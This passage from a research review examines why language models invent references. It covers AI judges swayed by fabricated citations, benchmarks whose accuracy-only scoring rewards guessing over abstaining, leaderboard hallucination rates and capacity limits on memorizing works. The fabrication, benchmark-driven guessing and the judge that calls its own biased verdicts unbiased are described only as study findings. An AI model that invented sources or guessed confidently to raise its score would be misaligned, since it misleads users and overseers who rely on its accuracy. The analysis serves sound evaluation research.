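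In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges changed their verdicts when a fake reference was added to an answer that had none. They had a language model invent a book, quotation or web address to support one answer of a pair. Six judges of that period kept their original verdict between 66% and 87% of the time, compared with 86% to 93% when the comparison was repeated unchanged. The fake reference therefore changed about 1 extra verdict in 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 24 in 100 for ChatGPT. Fake web addresses had less influence than fake books and quotations.

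This measures instability in grading, which is not quite the same as a reward for references, because a verdict that moves away from the answer with the fake citation counts the same as one that moves towards it. In their case studies, however, Ye and colleagues found judges openly giving citations, including fake ones, as a reason for their choice.

### When a false authority backfires

A claim to authority does not always help a wrong answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, added statements of authority to the wrong answers in several datasets and tested five models as judges. On one dataset of human preferences, the judges' average accuracy rose from 66% to 74%. On three others, it changed by two points or less. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, it fell by 11 to 17 points.

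Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt the model to check the answer more thoroughly. They did not test this, and the improvement from 66% to 74% accuracy may be partly noise. With nothing added, the same five models judging the same dataset averaged 73% in the paper's test of majority opinion and 69% in its test of answer order, and 74% is a smaller gain over those figures. The losses on factual questions are larger and appear in all four subjects. However, picking one of ten short options is quite different from comparing two long answers with reference lists.

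Other evidence suggests that citations can make models more sceptical. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark built from about 110,000 claims, which pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Seven models responded to the claims, and another model marked each response as correct or not. When a claim was true, adding a fabricated citation raised every model's error rate, by 3 to 22 points, and adding a real citation raised it for six of the seven.

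Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini made fewer errors when a false claim came with a fabricated citation, while both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more. On true claims, fabricated citations misled the same three models most often. This suggests that a citation made these three more likely to reject a claim, whether or not it was true, which is the opposite of deferring to sources. The journal's prestige made almost no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a source's authority sways models.

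In AuthorityBench, though, models responded to a single claim and were not asked to compare or grade answers. A model that doubts a cited claim in conversation may still choose a cited answer over an uncited one when asked which is better. The real citations for general-knowledge claims are also a weak comparison, because Khurana and colleagues had no matching sources for those claims and used citations from other subjects.

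### A direct test of fabricated citations

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test that the stronger view needs. The researchers took pairs of correct and incorrect answers to 500 questions about common misconceptions. They added fabricated citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the incorrect answers and left the correct ones plain. They then asked three recent models to choose the better answer. In a second run, they warned the models about being swayed by signs of authority.

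The study gives no accuracy for the same pairs without the added citations, so it is unclear how many errors the citations caused. Another of its tests helps because it used questions from the same source. In that test, the incorrect answers were phrased assertively and the correct ones hesitantly, and neither had citations.

| Judge | Correct choices, fabricated citations on wrong answers | The same, with a warning | Correct choices, assertive phrasing on wrong answers |
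|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

All three judges chose correctly more than 90% of the time when the wrong answer was merely worded confidently, so they evidently knew most of the facts. When the wrong answer contained fabricated citations and jargon, Gemma's accuracy fell to chance. Some of the difference may come from the particular questions in each set, but that is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of 20 to 40 points. This is strong evidence that fake scholarship can outweigh correctness for judges, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the citations rather than the institutional names and jargon that accompanied them.

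Claude Opus 4.6 chose wrongly in 106 cases. When Yin and colleagues asked it to review those verdicts for bias, it corrected only 28. Typically it identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still classed the original verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. So a judge can detect that a reference is invented and still not count it against the answer.

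The warning worked better, correcting 62 of the 106, and it is easy to add to a judge's instructions. But every citation in this test was fabricated and attached to a wrong answer, so a judge that ignored all citations or counted them against an answer would have scored well. In ordinary preference data, doing so would also take credit away from answers with real references. The warning does not identify which references exist, so a judge without that information would still need an existence check.

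## The view that benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. If two models know the same amount, the one that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher on average. This would be true even if every grader had a perfect answer key, whereas the previous two views depend on graders who overlook invented references or find them impressive.

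In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding guessing over abstaining is one reason confident falsehoods survive post-training. The paper appeared in *Nature*, after a 2025 preprint titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its authors include Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, who have worked at OpenAI, and Vempala, who is at Georgia Tech. Half of the paper proves that pretraining produces some false statements even when the text contains no errors. The other half, on incentives, is about why later training doesn't remove them.

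### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test question asks which paper first reported a result, and the model's best candidate has probability p of being right. If the test is graded on accuracy alone, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Guessing then scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing can earn a higher expected score than abstaining under any grader that gives only 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. If at least one possible answer is right, some candidate must have a positive probability of being right, however uncertain the model is, so giving that candidate has an expected score above 0.

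The classic remedy, familiar from some school exams, is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer and leave abstentions at zero. A guess is then worth

$$p-(1-p)L$$

on average. This is positive only if p(1 + L) is greater than L, so guessing pays only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A reference with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 under plain accuracy. If the grader deducts 3 points for an error, the expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8.

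| Penalty for an error (L) | Chance needed to justify a guess (t) | Average value of a 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving a credit of t for abstaining. If the credit is 0.75, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, so abstaining is again the better choice.

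The mathematics doesn't determine how large the penalty L should be. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but it gives no numbers, and any positive penalty fits that ranking. For references, the right penalty depends on the user. A student who will look up every suggested title might welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, while a lawyer about to file a brief would not.

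### How popular benchmarks score uncertainty

To find out how common accuracy-only scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks in mid-2025. They chose tests from two leaderboards that combine several tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and included two influential tests with their own leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. They include tests of multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and expert-level questions from dozens of fields. In SWE-bench, where models repair real software, a model scores zero whether it submits a patch that fails or admits failure.

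The exception is WildBench, in which a judge scores replies to real chatbot users out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence. The wider HELM project has hundreds of tests, some of which reward abstention. One test of social bias describes two people fleeing a crime scene and asks who was responsible, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge such tests, as well as benchmarks designed to measure hallucination, but argue that a good score on one of these can't make up for lower scores on the many tests that developers advertise.

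### Experiments with short factual questions

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as when a particular Mexican general was vice president. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two OpenAI models from 2025, both now superseded. They asked the questions once as written and once with an added instruction to make a best guess, because only correct answers earn credit.

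| Model | Added instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. Even a small penalty, anything above about 0.08 points per error, would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is more accurate, so its lower score without it came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

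The same figures show that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly. Without the instruction to guess, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. With the instruction, the share of all questions it answered correctly rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share it answered incorrectly rose by 55.9 points, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

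Kalai and colleagues call a question with such an instruction an *open rubric*, because the model can see how the test scores errors and abstentions. A closed rubric leaves out the instruction. In their main experiment, they examined which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors.

The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The test covered Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives average scores per question without and with the check, for penalties of 0 and 1.

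| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

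The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it reduced all four models' errors. With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

Part of that contrast comes from the experiment's design. When the open rubric set no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so the accuracy gains in that column don't show that abstaining became harmless. With a penalty of 1, the check helped under both kinds of rubric, and for three of the models it helped more when the question did not mention the penalty. The check's benefit seems to depend mostly on the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also lets researchers test whether a model can adjust its guessing to the stakes.

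Models generally abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but they still guessed too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. They may have learned a habit of guessing from earlier training, which would support the reward explanation. They may also have been poor at estimating their chances of being right, which is closer to a limit of capability. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

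Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are more like ordinary use, because few people tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when a question includes a penalty for wrong answers but still guess when a user simply asks for sources.

### The newest models when errors cost points

Since that survey, a prominent ranking has added a test that subtracts points for errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent model-testing company, launched the test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company later removed MMLU-Pro, one of the ten surveyed benchmarks, from its overall Intelligence Index and added AA-Omniscience as one of the replacements.

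The current version asks 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The company also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not get right. A rate of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of its answers were wrong.

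In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its scores imply that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers on fewer than 5% of questions. Fable 5.1 would rank ahead of Carbon on accuracy alone, but Carbon moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a correct answer.

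Google's models have changed most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original test, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new leaderboard, at 4%. Many of the questions have been replaced since the original test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but new questions are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

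In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had also fallen, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. A developer can therefore improve both measures from one model to the next. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe remains, however, because Astra would presumably have scored higher on accuracy if it had guessed on the questions it declined.

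Anthropic's models moved the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the earlier version of the test. Its accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, so its net score stayed level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* likewise attributes Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate of 50% to the model answering more often when uncertain. All of these developers could see the same public test, so its scoring rule evidently did not determine their choices.

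A model with little knowledge can easily achieve a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. This supports the argument in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. A useful test therefore has to count right answers as well.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when it doesn't know, it earns 6 index points for accuracy and all 5 for avoiding hallucination, or 11 in total. If it always guesses instead, its accuracy rises to 72% and earns 7.2 points, but it gets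 none of the 5 points for avoiding hallucination because every remaining failure is a wrong answer.

Abstaining scores clearly higher than guessing in this example, but the incentive to abstain applies to only a small part of the index. Under these weights, the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would lower the index score by about 0.3 of a point. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that still counts only correct answers, so the same guesses would raise the score there.

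### From choosing models to training them

Although benchmarks do not train a model by themselves, Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and training algorithms. If candidate versions differ in how readily they guess, a developer who picks the one with the highest accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses more readily.

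The evidence for this step is indirect. Google and OpenAI published results on several of the surveyed benchmarks when they released models. Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure for Gemini 3, although the benchmark's designers had not intended that use. These choices show that developers care about accuracy, but they don't show that developers have rejected a method for reducing fabrication because it lowered a score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains on most SimpleQA questions and is less accurate on them than the older o4-mini.

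Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, makes the stronger claim that post-training itself penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. This is true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards if the grading program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else, because the training reward is then the same as the benchmark's scoring rule.

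It is less clear that preference training rewards guessing over abstaining. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did mark refusals down more than factual errors, but any push towards guessing in preference training comes from what raters like and what they fail to notice, which the earlier explanations already cover.

A 0-or-1 reward encourages guessing more strongly when guesses are more likely to be right. Suppose training samples ten guesses and ten abstentions for one question. If each guess has a 30% chance of being right, about three will earn a reward, and training will make guessing more likely. If guesses have almost no chance of being right, all twenty samples score zero, and the reward does not distinguish a fabrication from an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right gains only 0.01 on average, so a penalty of about 0.01 for wrong guesses is enough to cancel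 the gain.

Most fabricated references are probably near-hopeless guesses of this kind. To cite a real but obscure paper, a model has to match its title and authors, which it will seldom do by luck. A 0-or-1 reward would neither penalize the fabrication nor directly reward it. Training would encourage fabrication only if a habit of guessing spread from questions where guesses often succeed to references, where they rarely do. That seems plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiments don't test it. Training a model with reinforcement learning that rewards abstention would test it.

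Benchmarks can also explain only so much about fabrication, because newer models invent fewer references than GPT-3.5 did, even though accuracy dominated the leaderboards while they improved. Kalai and colleagues accept that many methods reduce hallucination, but argue that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting them. Testing this argument would mean comparing actual fabrication rates with what they would have been if the leaderboards had penalized errors, which nobody can observe.

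### Whether the argument applies to references

The argument applies directly if the reference is itself the answer, as when a question asks who wrote the first paper on a subject. But most of the surveyed benchmarks ask for something else, such as a number, a letter or a working program. Like training rewards that check only the final answer, these benchmarks give a correct answer the same score with or without an invented reference, so guessing a reference has no advantage.

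When benchmarks score references, the result depends on what the grader checks. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, tests models on long business projects with thousands of supplied files. Its judges see the finished document but not the sources it cites. According to Artificial Analysis, they assess citations on "whether they are present, specific, and well-formed", and do not fail a document just because they cannot confirm a source.

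Under that rule, a well-formed invention earns the same credit as a real citation. A penalty for errors would not help, because it applies only to errors that the grader catches. If the grader catches an invented reference with probability d and otherwise gives it full credit, including a doubtful reference is worth

$$1-(1-p)\,d\,(1+L)$$

If p is 0.3 and the penalty is 3, the expected score for giving a reference is −1.8 when the grader catches every invention, but it is positive when the grader catches fewer than about 36%. If the penalty is 1, leaving the reference out is better only when the grader catches more than 71%. The problem may be small in AA-Briefcase, because most citations should point to supplied files, not published papers the model has to recall.

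It could be larger in legal work. In Harvey LAB-AA, a separate benchmark from the same company, models write legal documents from case files and score zero on any task in which judges find a serious hallucination. Harvey, the legal AI company that created the original test, had found in its own studies that hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one thorough answer over another. The check covers invented content attributed to the case files, but not citations to case law and statutes. The models work offline, so they have to cite any court decision missing from the files from memory, and the check would not catch an invented one.

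References also differ from short answers in that a model can leave one out and still answer the question. Suppose a model can offer six references that each have a 95% chance of being right and four that each have a 30% chance. If a benchmark only counts correct references, the full list scores 6.9 on average and the six alone score 5.7, so the model does better by including the doubtful four. If the benchmark also subtracts one point for each error, the full list averages 3.8 and the six alone average 5.4.

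Now suppose that the benchmark scores the whole answer 0 if any reference is false and 1 otherwise. If the chances are independent, the six safe references are all correct about 74% of the time, and all ten are correct less than 1% of the time. Leaving out the doubtful ones therefore scores far better, even though the benchmark gives no credit for saying "I don't know". The proof that guessing always wins covers the choice between answering and abstaining, but not the choice between a longer and a shorter list. For lists, whether anyone checks the references matters more than whether the benchmark has a special penalty for errors.

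A model that can search catalogues has less need to guess at references, but it will still sometimes need to abstain. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer. A user might, for example, ask for a study supporting a claim that no study supports. Search can't find such a paper, so a model that always supplies one will have to invent it or misuse a real one.

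Kalai and colleagues attribute invented references only partly to scoring. Their theory that models make errors on rarely repeated facts would predict few errors about references, because authors, publishers and other papers tend to mention a published work many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does, which would be a limit on what the model can do.

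## The view that models fabricate what they could not learn

Without search, a model can cite only works it learned about in training. According to the capability explanation, it has not learned most references well enough to reproduce them, so it writes something plausible instead. Naboulsi calls this the dominant view. If it is right, larger models and better retrieval should solve the problem.

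The best theoretical support for it is the proof by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining produces some falsehoods even from error-free text.

### Why predicting text leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a text with the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a finished text is valid. They show that any model that writes text can also be used to classify texts as valid or invalid, and that its mistakes in classifying set a minimum for its error rate in writing.

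Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. To test the classifier, draw half of the examples from the training text, which is all valid, and pick the other half at random from E. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and the classifier accepts x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 of the paper states that

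$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an erroneous text, and err_iiv is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The model errs at least about twice as often as the classifier. |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong texts than right ones, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the classifier accepts and those texts' share of the training text. If the classifier gets 15% of the test wrong, and |V|/|E| and δ add up to 3 percentage points, the model must err at least 27% of the time.

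In the proof, if the classifier accepts an erroneous text, the model must write that text with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the text's 1/(2|E|) share of the test.

If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model has given each of them a probability of 1/|E| or less. Suppose these texts make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. A model that matches the training text overall also gives about 20% of its probability to texts below the threshold. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% goes to errors.

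δ is small when a model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down. Post-training has no such effect. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has learned not to state falsehoods to be poorly calibrated, so the theorem limits base models much more than finished chatbots.

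### From birthdays to references

A model that has read enough English can tell a correctly spelled greeting from a misspelled one, even if it has never seen that greeting. It can't work out a person's birthday in the same way, because nothing in the name indicates the date. If the model didn't learn the date from its training text, it has to guess among 365 possibilities.

Theorem 3 covers facts of this kind. It assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that the training text sometimes abstains. If N is the number of training examples and S is the set of questions that they answer exactly once, then

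$$\text{err} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{|S|}{N}$$

The full version subtracts three terms: δ, one that shrinks as N grows, and one for the chance of guessing correctly, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model gets close to this minimum.

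A model may well reproduce a birthday it saw once. The share of facts that appear only once in a sample indicates how many facts are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample came up only once, the next birthday has roughly a one-in-five chance of being one the sample does not contain. The model cannot know that date, but a calibrated model will still state a date about as often as its training text does.

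In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples worsened the models' calibration and in some cases halved their errors. This fits the theorem, which allows fewer errors when miscalibration (δ) is larger.

By analogy, if 20% of references appeared exactly once in the pretraining text, a base model would get at least 20% of references wrong. The analogy is loose for two reasons. A request for sources usually has many acceptable answers, and a paper's title gives some clue to who wrote it because researchers keep publishing on the same subject. Kalai and colleagues also expect few references to appear only once, and they suspect the errors come from the model rather than the data.

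They prove a related result for models that cannot represent a pattern well. Their example is a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She was completely out of" or "He was completely out of", the previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It will get at least half of such cases wrong however much text it is trained on. Modern models handle this sentence easily, and nobody has shown that they have a comparable defect for references.

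The distinction between spelling and birthdays helps explain why invented references look so convincing. Every reference list in the training text shows the format, so a model can learn where the year and the italics go without remembering any particular work. It can also learn which journals publish on a subject, and since many journals number their volumes by year, it can often work out a volume that fits the date. The combination of title, authors and year is much more like a birthday, because a model that knows the field can narrow down the likely authors but has to have learned the particular paper to know who wrote it.

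### How often a model has to see a work

A model may not be able to reproduce a work even if it appears more than once in its training data. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

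For the works that exist, Niimi measured how closely each generated reference resembled the true one. The resemblance rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75). In a fitted curve, it began to rise quickly at about 90 citations. Some references were nearly word for word. The lowest citation count among these was about 1,250, but the sample was small, so this is not a general threshold. Citation counts are also a stand-in for how often a work appears in the training text, which OpenAI does not publish.

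Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals did. Niimi also concludes that models hardly learn publication years, since accuracy on the year had almost no relation to citations. But the prompt may have caused this result, because it was a request for recent papers and included a template with the year 2023. GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023 in all four of the error cases that Niimi describes in detail.

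Some errors persist even for very famous works. GPT-4.1 took the author list from a paper on generative adversarial networks with more than 19,000 citations and attached it to a survey-like title that matches none of those authors' papers. Niimi suggests that well-known works with similar titles and authors can interfere with one another. If so, frequent exposure to a work is not always enough for a model to cite it correctly.

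In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship on a larger scale. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. A verification service that Smith co-founded checked 8,913 references. In an audit by human reviewers, the service never passed an invented reference as real, but it failed to confirm some real ones. Smith and colleagues then scored the quality of each set of references from 0 to 1, based on accuracy and relevance.

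For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. On a topic with 100,000 works, the formula gives a model with 8 billion parameters a score of 0.17 and one with 405 billion a score of 0.72. On a topic with 100 works, the larger model's score falls to 0.40.

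Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B cited had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The capability view predicts this if a model learns the most repeated references first and has room for rarer ones only as it grows.

The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores, and models of the same size but with different training had scores up to 0.23 apart. The effect of topic is also hard to interpret, because a topic with a million papers has far more correct answers than one with 32. A model might do better on the larger topic even if it remembered each paper no more reliably.

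### Whether models lack storage or access

Storage experiments suggest a limit on how much a model can learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on artificial facts and estimated that they can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the estimated content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

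*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that a model's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its size, and that facts that rarely appear in training are hard to memorize. It estimates that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

As a rough calculation, suppose there are 100 million scholarly works and each reference takes 300 bits to store. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them all would use 15 billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters could store fewer than 7 million of the references even if it learned nothing else, but a model with a trillion parameters could store them all in 1.5% of its capacity. Limited storage can therefore explain why small models fail, but for the largest models, a better explanation seems to be that each work appears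 too rarely in the training data.

A large model may also have stored a fact but be unable to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it supply the missing detail. They then asked four questions about the same fact, two of which reversed the direction, for example by giving the venue and asking which band first played there.

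GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. The models were only slightly less likely to have stored rare facts than popular ones, but often more than 25 percentage points less likely to give them in answers.

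The test may exaggerate the gap somewhat. A model got credit for storing a fact if it succeeded on either of two tasks, but it had to succeed on all four questions to count as knowing the fact. The passage could also help it guess. Most papers probably appear in training text less often than facts in Wikipedia do, so the high storage figures may not apply to references. Still, the result weakens the claim that a model which invents a reference must never have learned a suitable real one. Calderon and colleagues suggest that post-training could improve access to stored facts, so it may also reduce some fabrication that looks like a lack of knowledge.

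### Whether larger and newer models stop inventing references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* compares models by size and by generation. It collected 69,557 references from ten models by six developers and searched for them in three scholarly databases. Under its main matching rule, the share of references it could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those figures overstate fabrication because the rule rejects many real works cited with small errors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also reports rates of 9.3% to 23.8% under a looser rule. These are probably closer to the share of references that do not exist, since a language model with web search checked 75 references that passed only the looser rule and found that 71 were real.

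| Comparison | Unconfirmed, main rule | Unconfirmed, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model: Llama 4 Scout → Maverick | 49.4% → 33.5% | 18.0% → 11.8% |
| Larger model: GPT-5-nano → GPT-5-mini | 23.3% → 11.4% | 17.8% → 9.3% |
| Newer model: GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5-mini | 45.3% → 11.4% | 16.7% → 9.3% |
| Newer model: Claude Haiku 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.8% → 56.8% | 19.2% → 22.8% |

The larger model did better in both size comparisons, as the capability view predicts. OpenAI's newer small model also did better than the older one, but Anthropic's did worse. A newer model can differ from its predecessor in training text, size and post-training, and the audit cannot separate their effects. The audit also left out the developers' largest models.

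Other results from the audit fit the idea that models invent what they have seldom seen. Under the main rule, models failed more often when asked for recent papers (74.1%) than for foundational ones (55.0%), and more often in structural engineering (50.1%) than in language technology and AI (26.6%). The rates for recent and foundational papers are both higher than the overall rate of about 42%, probably because the total includes prompts that listed real papers and asked the model to choose from them. If so, the overall figures understate how often models fail when they cite from memory.

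In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger and more recent models, including some released as late as May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked each model to supply it without searching the web. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that appeared in none of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

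These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was a fabricated one from a published paper, so there may have been no obvious real work to replace it. On the other hand, Topaz and colleagues classified responses by title, and even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half of the time. Typically it got the first author right and invented the co-authors. A stricter definition would count some of these references as fabricated too.

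Larger models did better here too. For every developer with models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest references to real papers with working identifiers. The figure was 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. But every model still fabricated some references. The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Extrapolating their formula suggests that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on both. The capability view therefore predicts that models will improve steadily with size but still fabricate, which is roughly what these tests found.

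Some newer models invent more references than older ones did. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba on research-level mathematics when they had no internet access. The 2026 models cited far more references than their 2025 predecessors, and the number of fake references per response rose in all four comparisons, even where the percentage of references that were fake did not rise.

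The paper's tentative explanation is that developers had trained these models to search for sources and rewarded them for citing what they found. Without a search tool, the models may have kept citing and invented the sources they would otherwise have looked up. Nobody has tested this. If it is right, the increase came from what training rewarded, not from a loss of knowledge.

### Whether access to sources stops fabrication

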